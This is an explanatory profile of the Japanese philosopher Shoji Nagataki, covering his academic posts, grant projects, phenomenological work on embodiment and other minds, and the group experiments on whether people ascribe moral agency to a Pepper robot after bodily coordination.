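# Shoji Nagataki: philosopher of mind, embodiment and robot ethics at Chukyo University

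## Who Shoji Nagataki is: posts, fields and collaborators

Shoji Nagataki (長滝祥司) is a Japanese philosopher of mind, body and technology, and a professor at Chukyo University in Nagoya. In the late 1990s Nagataki was working on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of the body, and twenty years later on whether a robot could be responsible for what it does. Papers from the years between cover touch, facial expressions, augmented-reality glasses and the way occupational therapists watch their patients. Most of this work concerns what a body has to do with having a mind and being a moral agent.

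### The basic terms

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Edmund Husserl began it in Germany around 1900. A phenomenologist who wants to understand how someone sees a cup starts from how the cup appears to that person, rather than from the light on the retina. The cup appears one side at a time, within reach of a hand, and with a back that the viewer takes for granted. In the 1940s and 1950s, Merleau-Ponty applied this kind of description to the body. He held that a person's body is what makes other things near or far, graspable or out of reach, rather than just one more object in the room.

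Embodiment here means that thought, perception and social understanding depend on having a certain kind of body. This implies that a being with a very different body would perceive and understand differently, and perhaps that a being with no body would not understand other people at all. In *暗黙知の認知現象学的研究*, the final report on a grant about tacit knowledge, Nagataki (2020) writes that most of daily experience consists of perception and action that people are not conscious of, and that this rests mainly on bodily know-how. The report's main example is the skill of grasping another person's state of mind without trying.

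The other two terms come from ethics. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, since it is wrong to hurt a baby but unreasonable to blame one for crying. It is less clear whether anything could be an agent without being a patient, though a robot is the obvious candidate.

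The debate about robots' moral status began with agency, according to a survey by Jiro Inohara (猪ノ原, 2022), *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論*. Philosophers asked whether and how people can assign responsibility to the robot itself. Some then asked whether people owe robots moral consideration, or even rights. Inohara also describes a "relational" approach, which avoids searching for facts about a robot's sentience or consciousness because that search has little hope of success. Nagataki's titles on robots are nearly all about agency, but several concern when people *ascribe* morality to a robot, which is a question about the people as much as the machine.

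### Posts and education

The dates below come from *Nagataki Syoji*, the researcher's entry in KAKEN, the public database of Japan's state research grants. They are the years in which grant records list each post, not dates of appointment. The years 1999 and 2000 are missing because the database has no project under Nagataki's name for them.

| Years in the grant records | Post at Chukyo University |
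|---|---|
| 1997 | Lecturer, 教養部 (liberal arts division) |
| 1998, 2001 | Associate professor, 教養部 |
| 2002–2007 | Professor, 教養部 |
| 2008–2019 | Professor, 国際教養学部 (School of International Liberal Studies) |
| 2020–2026 | Professor, 国際学部 (School of Global Studies) |

So Nagataki's rank has stayed the same since 2002, and the later changes are of school. The dean at the time, Ito (伊藤), explains the first of these in *巻頭言*, a foreword to a faculty publication. In April 2008 the liberal arts division became a school with its own students. Its teachers now had to give those students a specialist education while keeping up the general courses for the whole university, which Ito compared to having one's legs pulled in opposite directions. The English name of that school comes from an author's note by another professor there. Chukyo opened the School of Global Studies in April 2020, the year in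 which Nagataki's entry changes again.

Nagataki's doctorate is very probably from Tohoku University in Sendai, which awarded a doctorate of letters in practical philosophy on 26 March 1996 for a thesis titled *真理の起源* ("The Origin of Truth"). The university's digital copy garbles part of the author's given name, but the surname and the last character of the given name match Nagataki's. The subject also fits, because Merleau-Ponty had considered "The Origin of Truth" as a title for the unfinished book that became *The Visible and the Invisible*, and Nagataki's first recorded grant, a year after the thesis, was for work on late Merleau-Ponty.

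In the thesis, the author wants to relativise the natural-scientific picture of the world, which many people since the nineteenth century have treated as absolute, and to describe the world as people first perceive it, before that picture, and the *logos* that arises there. *Logos* here covers problems such as objectivity and the standing of ideal truths, which the author thinks Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* did not examine deeply enough.

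### Twenty-two grants

KAKEN lists 22 projects under Nagataki's name, 12 of them led by Nagataki. Masayoshi Shibata led four, Tetsuya Kono three, and Junichi Murata, Kiyotaka Naoe and a researcher at Kyoto University named Yamada (山田純栄) one each. The grant titles show a clear drift over nearly thirty years, though they are a crude guide to Nagataki's thinking because applicants write titles partly for the reviewers.

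The first project (1997–98) was on late Merleau-Ponty and relativism, the view that truth holds only relative to something such as a culture or a language. In the second (2001–02), Nagataki proposed to rebuild the theory of language and realism "with embodiment as the axis". Cognitive science first appears in the titles in 2003, with a study of the "archaeology of the body". From 2007 to 2019, Nagataki used the name "cognitive phenomenology" for this mixture in the Japanese titles of four consecutive grants. The grants were small, with direct costs of 2.8 million yen for the 2013–16 one and 3.3 million for the 2016–19 one.

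If the thesis is Nagataki's, its early attempt to limit the claims of science is in tension with the aim of the 2013–16 project. Nagataki (2017) describes that aim in *心の記述学を作る* as broadening and deepening the ways of *naturalising* the mind, that is, of explaining it by methods continuous with natural science. The title of the 2010–12 grant, which refers to a "methodological extension of the science of the mind", suggests how the two could fit together. On that reading, science may study the mind, provided that its methods include careful description of how people experience and observe each other.

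Robots came in through somebody else's grants. Shibata's first project with Nagataki (2004–06) was a philosophical study of cognitive systems with consciousness and emotions, and the three that followed moved steadily towards hardware:

- "Philosophy of Cognitive Robotics" (2007–10)
- "Toward constructing robots with intentional agency" (2011–14)
- "Philosophy of 'mind and Society' through Making Robots with Personality" (2015–18)

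Nagataki took the lead only after that, with a project for 2019–23 whose English title is "A robotic study on the origin and future of morality". The Japanese title, in KAKEN's *長滝 祥司*, describes the method more specifically as the "robotic construction" of moral agents. The project had a category A grant, two steps above the category C grants that had funded most of Nagataki's own projects until then. It built on a collaboration with Shibata that was by then fifteen years old.

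A third group of projects deals with technology and surroundings. Murata (2009–12) and Kono (2012–16 and 2017–21) led work on "ecological phenomenology", which combines phenomenology with the psychology of James J. Gibson. Gibson held that animals perceive *affordances*, the actions their surroundings allow. For example, a chair allows an adult to sit and a cat to hide underneath. Naoe, at Tohoku University, led a project on the Japanese philosophy of technology and how to make it better known abroad (2018–20).

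Nagataki's newest project (2025–27) is titled "The Dynamics of Superstructure and Substructure: An Integrative Approach Toward a New Physicalism". Physicalism is the view that everything real is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Its title suggests a position very different from the relativism of 1997.

### Collaborators

Most of the papers on robots and morality have seven or eight authors from three or four disciplines. It is rarely possible to tell whose idea a given claim was, so it is fairest to credit them all.

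Shibata is the philosopher with the longest record in the group. Shibata, Nagataki and Tadashi Mino edited a 2008 book on the riddle of emotion and qualia (感情とクオリアの謎), the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. By October 2022 Shibata was professor emeritus of Kanazawa University and still taking part in the group's work. At a meeting of the 2019–23 project, Shibata presented a personal version of the group's conditions for a robot to count as a moral agent (*ロボットが道徳的行為者となるための３条件*, 2022). Two more philosophers, Tatsuya Kashiwabata and Toshihiko Miura, wrote for the 2008 book and later joined the robot papers. *Robot As Moral Agent*, a 2017 poster by Nagataki, Shibata and colleagues, lists Kashiwabata at Keio University and Miura at the University of Tokyo.

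The same poster lists Takashi Hashimoto at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Takeshi Konno at the Kanazawa Institute of Technology. They work on modelling and robotics, and the group probably depended on them for its robots. Konno is first author of a 2014 paper on how people judge a robot after learning that it was not looking where they thought. Hideki Ohira, of Nagoya University, and Juri Kato are the psychologists. Kato is first author of a 2022 study of how people judge robots in written scenarios.

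Nicola Liberati, a philosopher of technology, worked with Nagataki under a 2014–16 grant on augmented reality, which lays computer images over what a person sees. Nagataki held the grant under a scheme for fellows of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Liberati was presumably the fellow, since the papers KAKEN lists under the grant are joint work by the two. In 2018 they published a paper on human vulnerability under the gaze of robots.

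Satoru Hirose worked with Nagataki on mind and body, the other half of Nagataki's work. They co-authored a 2007 paper in the journal *Human Studies*, a 2010 talk in Lisbon about describing mental states and bodily behaviour, and "Mediated Minds" in the journal *Glimpse*. Kono, a philosopher at Rikkyo University, has shared five projects with Nagataki, as Shibata has, but only two recorded publications or talks to Shibata's 22, which suggests a looser partnership.

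KAKEN often enters the same item several times when more than one grant supported it, so its count of 225 products includes duplicates. Nagataki's 2022 book on the body as a medium appears four times. The database's list of 52 co-researchers is incomplete, since it omits Hirose. It includes two philosophers from outside Japan, Shaun Gallagher and Jean-Michel Roy, each of whom shared one project with Nagataki. Both are well known for bringing phenomenology and cognitive science together, which had been the aim of Nagataki's grant projects since 2003.

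### Work under way in 2026

In 2026 Nagataki is a professor in Chukyo's School of Global Studies and takes part in three grant-funded projects. One, the project on a new physicalism, has an exploratory grant until 2027. Other people lead the other two, which run until 2029. Kono, at Rikkyo, leads "Joining Bodies/Intercorporeal Phenomenology of Art". The term "intercorporeal" goes back to Merleau-Ponty and refers to how people's bodies respond to one another before anyone puts anything into words.

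Yamada's more practical project at Kyoto University concerns visual memory and help with daily life for people with high-functioning autism. It uses the Rey complex figure, a test in which a person copies an intricate line drawing and later redraws it from memory. KAKEN files the study under clinical nursing, but Nagataki's involvement as a philosopher follows from earlier work with Yamada. In 2015 the two had already published two papers with Junya Mizuno (水野準也) on what occupational therapists notice when they watch a patient move, and how they use those observations to reach a judgement about the patient's mind.

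## The body and the science of mind, 1997 to 2022

### From the perceived world to the body

Nagataki's early work on the perceived world dealt with Husserl as well as Merleau-Ponty. Open Commons of Phenomenology, an online bibliography, lists a 1998 chapter by Nagataki titled "Husserl and Merleau-Ponty: The Conception of the World". Late in life, Husserl argued that physics starts from the everyday world of things people can see and handle, which he called the lifeworld, and that scientists forget this when they take their equations for the only true description. Merleau-Ponty agreed, but while Husserl traced the lifeworld to the activity of consciousness, Merleau-Ponty traced it to the body, which can find its way around a room before anyone reflects on the room.

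On this view, the world is always the world as some body in some culture perceives it, which makes it hard to explain why a theorem should hold for everybody. The keywords that KAKEN lists under Nagataki's own projects include cultural relativism, linguistic relativism, universality and "ideality", and they most likely date from the first two grants. Phenomenologists use "ideality" for the status of things like the number seven, which has no location and is the same for everyone. A philosopher who starts from the body has to explain how creatures that begin by looking and grasping come to think about such things. Nagataki and Hirose raised much the same problem for cognitive science in their 2007 paper in *Human Studies*, "Phenomenology and the Third Generation of Cognitive Science".

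### The argument of 2007

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers. It is usually divided into three generations. The first generation, from the 1950s on, treated thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, roughly as a computer program does. In the 1980s the connectionists turned to networks of simple units that learn from examples. Both groups could mostly ignore the body. The third generation, from about 1990, treated the body and its surroundings as part of thinking.

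One example comes from a 1995 study of baseball fielders by Michael McBeath and colleagues, which Nagataki and Hirose cite. A fielder built on first-generation principles would estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate where it will land, and run there. McBeath and colleagues proposed that real fielders run so that the ball keeps moving along a straight line in their view, which brings them to the right place without calculating the landing point.

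Researchers differ on what the third generation includes. researchmap's *Research Projects* describes another Japanese project that counted Gibson's ecological psychology and enaction as the two main contributions to it. Enaction is a theory, associated with the biologist Francisco Varela, in which perceiving is a kind of acting. That project also looked to Merleau-Ponty for a philosophical basis. Nagataki and Hirose add robotics, meaning work on humanoid robots in the spirit of Gibson.

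Their argument begins with what the phenomenology of the body and the third generation have in common. Both reject the idea, which goes back to Descartes, that the mind knows the world through inner representations, or stand-ins for things outside. Both therefore face the objection that catching a ball may need no representations, but planning next year's holiday does, since the holiday is not there to look at. Critics mock a theory that stops at perception and movement as "phenomenology without a head", because it leaves out most of what people ordinarily call thinking.

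The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had defended the headless part. His *Merleau-Ponty and Recent Cognitive Science* (2006) presents Merleau-Ponty as holding that skilful coping, the most basic intelligent behaviour, can and must be understood without representations of any kind. Nagataki and Hirose accept that this work is important but think researchers must also study the more advanced behaviour that does involve representations and explain how the two levels connect. They also think the nickname is unfair to Merleau-Ponty, who saw the gap and in later years worked on the link between perception and language.

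Nagataki and Hirose turn to developmental psychology for that link, especially Michael Tomasello's work on how children learn to speak. Around their first birthday, babies begin to look where an adult is looking, and to point so that the adult will look too. Psychologists call this joint attention. Nagataki and Hirose argue that perception becomes "quasi-public" in such moments. A cup that was only something for the baby to grab is now also something that two people are looking at together, so a word can attach to it. Tomasello's account leaves out embodiment, which Nagataki and Hirose want to add. They call the resulting research programme a "cognitive phenomenology of the body".

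This account is plausible for the word "cup", but it is far from explaining "seven" or "justice", which nobody can point at. The 2007–09 grant followed up the paper, and in *On language and embodiment* Nagataki reports finding primitive forms of linguistic cognition already present in perception. That narrows the gap between perception and simple words, but the original objection concerns abstract words, which the research has mostly yet to explain.

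### Three kinds of access to a mind

After 2007, cognitive phenomenology became a method as well as a programme. The method depends on a distinction between three kinds of access to a mind. People have first-person access to their own toothaches. Scientists have third-person access through brain scans, reaction times and other outside measurements. People have second-person access to each other in ordinary dealings, as when someone sees that a friend is annoyed.

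According to *The cognitive phenomenology of bodily behavior*, KAKEN's summary of Nagataki's 2010–12 grant, European philosophers traditionally took a first-person approach to the mind, while scientists took a third-person one. The project aimed to connect the two through the phenomenological idea that other people's minds show in their behaviour and faces. On this view, someone who sees a colleague bang down a cup sees the irritation directly, rather than inferring it from the noise.

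If that is right, an outside observer can describe a mental state, and the description has advantages over both introspection and physical measurement. Nobody else can check a person's introspective report of irritation, but a second observer can look at the same gesture and agree or disagree that it was irritated. An instrument can measure how hard the cup hit the table, but not what the gesture meant.

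Nagataki's report on the 2013–16 grant presents this as a new way of naturalising the mind. The standard way is to reduce mental states to physical states of the body, especially the brain. Nagataki proposes to start by treating the body as both a collection of physical states and a collection of meanings. A reductionist will reply that the meanings are just a convenient way of describing the physical states, and the proposal does not conclusively refute this. In practice, it means collecting data on both the physical states and the meanings involved in the same events, then checking whether the two correspond.

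If understanding other people is tacit bodily know-how, as Nagataki holds, someone who reads faces well may also struggle to explain how they do it. But the method depends on people describing this skill, so it makes sense to start with people who watch others for a living.

### What occupational therapists see

Occupational therapists help people with illnesses or injuries manage everyday tasks such as cooking and dressing, and much of their job is watching how someone moves. The two papers that Yamada, Nagataki and Mizuno published in 2015 drew on data from therapists, and Nagataki describes how the project collected such data.

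Several hundred people filled in two questionnaires. One was the State-Trait Anger Expression Inventory, which distinguishes "anger-out", the tendency to show anger, from "anger-in", the tendency to keep it inside. The other measured psychopathic traits such as coldness and impulsiveness. The researchers picked six people with scores more than one standard deviation from the average, about two from each of three groups: those who show their anger, those who have little anger to show or hide, and those who show their anger and also score high for psychopathy. They filmed these six doing a practical task with clear steps.

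Therapists and a comparison group of laypeople watched the films, guessed which type each person was, and described in detail the movements that had led to each guess. The researchers checked whether therapists with more years of experience guessed correctly more often, and analysed the descriptions with a standard scheme that therapists use to assess movement in daily tasks.

Nagataki reports that the skill improves with experience, "to a certain extent". The descriptions were also regular enough to suggest that therapists could share a general vocabulary for what they see, which would help beginners learn the skill. Both findings fit the idea of a bodily skill that people can train. But the films showed only six people, and the "correct" answers came from what those people had written about themselves in a questionnaire. A therapist who spotted anger that the filmed person did not admit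 to would have been marked wrong.

A companion study reversed the method by having people describe their own movements. In one part, experienced footballers controlled a pass and took a shot, then watched themselves on video and explained what they had done. In another, twelve players in teams of four played twelve five-minute games in front of four cameras, and later described roughly the last five seconds before selected goals. Nagataki regards the two studies as complementary, because a player's account of a shot also describes how the player understood it from the inside.

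### Emotion and the physical body

While guessing at the character of the people on film, the observers tended to trace those people's movements with their own bodies. Nagataki took this as a hint that the observers were using mirror neurons, cells, first found in monkeys, that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. This hypothesis led to a brain experiment.

*On Emotion and Embodiment* (Nagataki 2020), an invited paper in the journal *科学哲学*, takes up an old argument about whether emotions belong to nature or culture. (The paper's Japanese title means "Emotion and Body", and KAKEN dates it 2019.) The psychologist Paul Ekman gave the classic statement of the nature side, describing from the 1970s typical facial expressions for fear, anger, disgust, joy and sadness that looked similar across cultures (Ruhr University Bochum, *Philosophy of Emotions*, 2024).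 Psychologists still disagree about how reliably anyone can judge an emotion from a face. Nagataki argues that whether emotions belong to nature or culture depends on which aspect of the body one looks at, and that the two need not exclude each other. For example, one person might point to the muscles that tighten in an angry face and another to the rules about when one may look angry at one's boss, and both could be right.

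Nagataki also rejects the idea that the physical body is natural and society adds the rest. He maintains that the body involved in emotion is social "even at the physical level". The evidence is an experiment, almost certainly the one from the 2018–19 grant under which KAKEN lists the paper.

Nagataki describes the experiment's design in *Philosophy and cognitive science on facial expressions*. Fifteen observers, six of them occupational therapists, watched films of people doing creative work, some of whom had a strong tendency to show anger and some a weak one. The observers judged intuitively which tendency each person had while scalp electrodes recorded their brain waves. They then watched the films again and said which movements had led to their judgements, and the researchers sorted these statements into ten categories. The observers also did a task about ascribing morality to the people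 they had judged quick to show anger, an early link to the robot experiments.

The researchers were looking for a change in the mu rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles per second over the areas that control movement. It is strong when a person sits still and weakens when the person moves or watches somebody else move. In the report for the following year, Nagataki wrote that waves in this band did weaken while the observers were judging. Nagataki took this to mean that the observers were mapping the other person's movements onto their own motor areas, in effect imitating them without moving, and were also reading the person's intentions and emotions. On this interpretation, even a physical description of the observer's body would have to mention the other person's body.

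The result is suggestive, but it does not establish all of that. Rhythms in this band also weaken when people pay attention to something, and the fifteen observers were only half the number Nagataki was aiming for. Imitation is unlikely to be the full explanation anyway. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the philosophers Leda Berio and Albert Newen treat recognizing emotion as part of forming an overall impression of a person, which draws on the situation and on background knowledge. Copying a gesture would not give an observer that knowledge, for example that the person on film had just lost a job. Nagataki's observers had to give something like an overall impression, since they were judging a lasting tendency rather than a passing mood.

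### Can anyone trust the observers?

All of this work relies on people's reports of what they noticed, and psychologists have good reasons to distrust such reports. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. A therapist who says "it was the way she put down the scissors" could be making the same mistake. Training might even make it worse by supplying a professional-sounding explanation for a hunch.

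The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends the cautious approach of treating first-person reports as evidence only of what people believe about their own minds, and considers this normal scientific practice. Nagataki wants to learn more from them. He reports that the brain waves changed while observers were watching the scenes they later picked out as the basis for their judgements. The brain data therefore support the reliability of first-person reports "to some extent".

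The idea is clever because the brain recording came before the explanation, so the observers could not have adjusted the recording to fit. But according to Nagataki's account of the design, the analysis compared brain activity during the chosen movements with activity during a baseline task. To show that the observers had picked the right moments, it would need to compare the chosen movements with the rest of the film. The rhythm may have been weak throughout the film, in which case any scene would have passed the test. Even a perfect match in timing would show only when something caught an observer's attention, not whether it was the scissors or the sigh that came with them.

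Nagataki evidently did not think the matter closed either, since the next grant, for 2020–21, had "the reliability of first-person reports" in its title.

### Glasses, skin and the body as a medium

If perception depends on the body, equipment that people wear should change what they perceive. Postphenomenology, a branch of the philosophy of technology founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde, studies how devices alter what people perceive and do. Ihde wrote a chapter for a book that Nagataki edited in 2004, and Nagataki places the tacit-knowledge project within postphenomenology.

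The title of the paper on augmented-reality glasses by Liberati and Nagataki (2015) refers to the glasses' "non-neutrality" and to their effects on both the person who looks and the "givenness" of the object, meaning the way it presents itself in experience. While ordinary spectacles make a street sharper, augmented-reality glasses can put an arrow on the pavement that the wearer sees and the person next to the wearer does not. By the reasoning of the 2007 paper, this difference matters because two people need to be looking at the same thing before they can attach a word to it.

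"Touching the World as It Is" (2016) moves from sight to touch. A person can see something without being seen, but cannot touch it without being touched by it. A body that touches the world can therefore be hurt by it. Nagataki describes that year's work as leading from skin and touch to human vulnerability, which soon became central to the writings on robots.

Nagataki's 2022 book from the University of Tokyo Press, *メディアとしての身体* ("The Body as a Medium"), covers both the body and its tools. Its subtitle, as given by KAKEN, states the thesis that the body is an interface for exchange with the world and with other people. He had been developing the idea since at least 2011. In a paper from that year, listed by Open Commons of Phenomenology, Hirose and Nagataki considered the body, technology and affordance as candidates for what mediates people's knowledge of the external world.

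The word "interface" can misleadingly suggest a mind that sits behind the body and operates it like a control panel, which is the Cartesian picture Nagataki and Hirose set out to replace. The subtitle of "Emotion and Body" instead describes self and other as a surface. If the self is what appears in faces and movements, there is no hidden operator. Robots also have surfaces, so this view makes the question about them harder to dismiss.

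## Robots as moral agents: argument and experiments, 2007 to 2019

### From shared attention to shared rules

The group around Shibata and Nagataki first studied the robot's gaze. In their joint-attention studies of 2010 to 2014, a person and a robot looked at the same thing, and the researchers asked when the person would take the robot to be looking on purpose. Someone who follows a friend's gaze to a bird assumes that the friend means to look at it, but wouldn't assume that a sunflower intends to share a sunbather's view just because both face the same way.

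In Konno's 2014 test, people learned that a robot had not been looking where they thought. The test is neat because this information doesn't change how the robot moved. If people then think differently of the robot, they must have been responding to what they believed it was attending to, as well as to its turning head. Konno continued to work on the subject, and Shibata lists a 2019 paper by Konno on the mechanisms of intentional joint attention in the project record *Philosophy of "mind and Society" through Making Robots with Personality*.

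Holding a machine responsible requires more than crediting it with an intention. A dog can look at a ball intentionally, but few people would hold the dog morally responsible for what follows. Shibata addressed what else is required in a 2010 thought experiment, which Inohara recounts. A "new Crusoe" lives alone in an empty universe. It remembers the society that produced it, but it belongs to no community and never will. Shibata argues that this being has things it wants to do but nothing it *ought* to do, because there is nobody from whose point of view its acts could be wrong. Ethics therefore arises for an agent only if its community includes others with the same rights and duties.

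Shibata then argued that such a community is possible only if its members understand each other's minds well enough to explain actions by beliefs and desires, and respond to each other with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The joint-attention work is therefore relevant to ethics, because interpreting someone's gaze as deliberate is an early part of understanding other minds.

### The argument from irreplaceability

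By 2017 the group had an argument about what else a robot would need. Eight people signed it: Nagataki, Shibata, Kashiwabata, Hashimoto, Konno, Ohira, Miura and Shinichi Kubota of Kanazawa University. Nagataki and colleagues state it very briefly, and it comes to this:

1. Robots can live together with human beings only if they are moral agents.
2. A moral agent bears a responsibility that nobody else can take over.
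3. An agent is irreplaceable in this way only if it has an inner world that others cannot directly experience, as nobody can directly experience another's pain.
4. So robots that are to live with human beings must have an inner world.

In the opening premise, the group uses "live together" in a more demanding sense than the ordinary one. In Shibata's final report on the 2015–18 grant, the robot in question is no longer a tool, and people have to settle rules with it on the basis of mutual respect. On that reading the premise is close to a definition, and the argument depends mainly on the other two premises. In the ordinary sense the premise looks false, since people live happily with dogs and dishwashers.

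Hashimoto, Konno, Nagataki and colleagues explain irreplaceability in *ロボットは道徳的な行為主体になり得るか,＜個性＞を持ち得るか* (2018). If a robot that is a moral agent does something antisocial, people will not attribute the act to a bug or blame the manufacturer. They will also not blame another robot of the same model, even an indistinguishable one. An insurer can still pay for the damage without being guilty of the act. Hashimoto was still using the idea five years later in a slide in Hashimoto (2023), *Knowledge and Morality in AIs, Robots, and Us*, which has the words "You must be responsible!" and rules out the programmer and any other robot.

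It is less obvious why any of this requires an inner world. If two identical robots are in a room and one pushes a man over, a security camera is enough to identify which one did it. An inner world is also not sufficient for responsibility, since newborn babies feel pain but are not responsible for their actions.

Shibata gave the fullest answer in a 2022 talk, using an example set on a railway platform. If someone bumps into you from behind and you knock the next person onto the track, your body caused the fall, but you did nothing others can blame you for. If you push that person deliberately, the act is yours. Shibata holds that the difference lies in the agent's own decision, and that others treat the agent as the final decider because they cannot see into or share the world in which the agent decides.

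This explains why responsibility requires a decision, but it doesn't show that a decision requires experience. Philosophers disagree about that. According to Inohara's survey, Kenneth Himma argues that it does, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment by definition aims to make someone feel bad, so a being that feels nothing cannot be responsible. A philosopher named Sasaki (佐々木) takes the opposite view, which must be wrong if the irreplaceability argument is to hold. Sasaki follows John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tie responsibility to a mechanism that responds suitably to reasons. Such a mechanism need not involve conscious deliberation, and Sasaki thinks it may be easier to inspect in a robot than in a human.

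The group's 2019 paper, "Can Morality Be Ascribed to Robot?", sorts the conditions for a robot to be a moral agent into cognitive-behavioural, ontological and normative ones. These labels fit the group's earlier argument fairly well. A cognitive-behavioural condition concerns what the robot can do, and the group had argued in 2017 that a robot needs bodily and psychological abilities similar to those of the people who are to accept it. An ontological condition concerns what kind of thing the robot is, so having an inner world would come under this heading. A normative condition concerns whether the robot is subject to moral demands and can answer for breaking them.

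### Kaito and the handles

The project's subject was 個性, which the group translates as "personality", and at first the researchers tried to give a robot a personality in the everyday sense. They bought a SoftBank robot, named it Kaito, and wrote conversation scripts for a stubborn, pushy character and an accommodating, indecisive one, and later for a sceptical, anxious one. Shibata reports that the choice of character made no important difference when people interacted with the robot.

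The philosophical account of personality then offered a way around the engineering problem. If having a personality means being a moral agent, rather than having a distinctive set of traits, the researchers did not need to program a character. They could have people do something with a robot and measure whether their moral judgements about it changed.

On the 2017 poster, Nagataki and colleagues describe a task in which two partners each rotate a handle and try to match the other's position without speaking, choosing speed and direction as they go. The task was inspired by the historian William McNeill's work on how dancing and drilling together bind people into groups.

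The poster contains two hypotheses about this task that are in tension. One is that people ascribe more moral agency to a partner with whom they coordinate well, because coordination involves some mutual understanding. The other is that people make more moral demands on a partner in whom they sense a rich inner world, and that they sense it when the partner resists. In the poster's example, two people agree to eat lunch together, and then one makes the other eat something quite unexpected. The second person loses the initiative and feels sharply that someone else is at the table. With the handles, the richest experience should therefore come from matching, falling out of step, and then finding a new rhythm that the other partner has started.

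The plan was to divide 40 right-handed male students among four conditions. Some would have a human partner face to face and others a human partner back to back. The rest would work with Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, which would either take turns in a complicated, humanlike way (the "rich" robot) or do something simple (the "poor" one). Each participant would then face three moral tests:

- **The trolley problem.** A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a lever can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the usual version people say what they would do. Here they hear that their partner from the handle task has pulled the lever, and they judge the partner's responsibility.
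- **The dictator game.** The participant divides a sum such as 1,000 yen with the partner, who has no say. Someone who thinks Pepper has no use for money should keep it all.
- **The ultimatum game.** One player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept a single yen. People often refuse mean offers anyway, and so pay to punish the proposer.

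The design was somewhat different in the 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues. Participants were to reverse direction now and then, with no instruction to match their partner. A screen or a sun-visor blindfold would block eye contact, the central cue in the earlier studies, leaving only movement. The researchers also added an ultimatum game with the roles reversed, in which the partner proposes to keep 900 yen and leave the participant 100.

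### What the experiment found

Nagataki, Shibata and colleagues (2018), in *On The Robot As A Moral Agent*, took the work to a conference in Palma in September 2018, where they presented the first results. Shibata's final report of 2019 covers three conditions. The single robot it describes was an obedient one that kept following the participant's movements. The report gives the direction of the differences without figures:

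| | Human, back to back | Human, face to face | Obedient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of the handles | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Pulling the lever | Less of a moral problem | More of a moral problem | About the same as back to back |
| Money given in the dictator game | No large difference from face to face | No large difference from back to back | Nearly everyone gave half |
| Refusal of unfair offers | Less often | More often | Most often |

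The most surprising result is that participants turned down the robot's offers most often. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had found that people rejected unfair offers from a human more often than the same offers from a computer. In the project's annual report, Shibata (2018) cautiously called the findings the "germ" of seeing robots as moral subjects.

The results also contradict what the group had predicted in 2017. The poster is inconsistent about the poor robot, which has a random mechanism in one place but simply tracks the participant in the task description, as the obedient robot did. The group predicted that people would not hold such a machine responsible, would give it almost nothing, and would treat it very selfishly. In the 2018 paper, the simple control is a robot that reverses at random, and a robot that adapts to its partner is expected to attract moral attribution, though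 less than a human would. The results roughly support this later prediction.

It is unclear whether coordination caused the moral attribution. The two human conditions suggest that it might have, since people who faced each other matched better and judged more strictly, but facing someone does more than improve timing. If coordination were the cause, the robot, which had the best coordination, should have been judged most strictly on the trolley problem. Instead, it was judged the same as a person sitting behind the participant. The resistance hypothesis could explain this, since a machine that always follows never takes the initiative, but testing that would require the rich robot.

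In *A robotic study on the origin and future of morality* (2019), Nagataki concludes that people ascribe morality to a machine after even simple bodily coordination. The three conditions in Shibata's report provide much stronger evidence that this happens after coordination than that coordination causes it. To show causation, the researchers would need to compare the obedient robot with one that ignored its partner, or with a Pepper that stood still. Japanese students apply the same moral norms to humans and robots, according to the title of a 2016 study by Takanori Komatsu that the 2018 paper cites, so perhaps students would have blamed Pepper just as much without touching a handle.

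The money games are also hard to interpret. A participant who refuses 100 yen from Pepper may be punishing Pepper or may be annoyed with whoever programmed it. Splitting the money equally with a robot could be respect for the robot or good manners in front of the experimenters. It would have helped to ask participants what they thought the robot would lose.

Nagataki also reports an experiment closer to the hypothesis about resistance. The group compared human pairs with human-machine pairs on synchrony and turn-taking. When the machine had learned patterns that imitated a human partner, people found it quite hard to tell whether they were interacting with a person or a machine. This result concerns whether a machine seems human, so it doesn't yet establish that people would blame such a machine more. It does suggest that a few movements, with no face or voice, can create much of the impression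 that somebody is there.

### Who can be hurt

Liberati and Nagataki's "Vulnerability under the gaze of robots" (2018) turns from how people treat robots to how robots affect people. The obvious background is Jean-Paul Sartre's account of being looked at, in which a man peering through a keyhole hears footsteps and is suddenly ashamed because he has become something another person can see and judge. An object such as a vase cannot make anyone feel this way, so if a robot's gaze can, the person it looks at is already treating it as having a point of view, whether or not it has one.

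The paper's title refers to human vulnerability, which is connected to the machine vulnerability Nagataki had discussed in a March 2017 talk in Brussels, "Embodiment and Sympathy: Machine's Vulnerability". In the terms of "Touching the World as It Is", a robot that watches people but cannot be hurt would have sight without touch, and would always be watching from safety. In the 2019 report, Nagataki names death and vulnerability among the things humans would have to share with very different beings in order to live with them, and proposes using them to gauge how deep that shared life could be.

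The argument goes back to Shibata's 2010 work, which, according to Inohara, started from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of plain facts that explain why people need the kinds of rules they have. People can hurt each other, are roughly equal in power, and have limited altruism, resources, understanding and strength of will. If people could not hurt each other, a rule against violence would have little point. Inohara also mentions the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya, who thinks the greatest difficulty in making an AI a legal person is that it may lack vulnerability and individuality. A robot with a backup copy illustrates both problems. Its owner may lose only an afternoon if it is destroyed, and it is not clear which copy should be held responsible for what the original did.

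Making robots fragile would not be enough, though, because vases are fragile too. People feel sympathy for a creature that can be hurt because the injury matters *to the creature*, which requires an inner world. The argument from vulnerability therefore depends on the same disputed premise as the one from irreplaceability and cannot replace it.

### Does treating a robot as an agent make it one?

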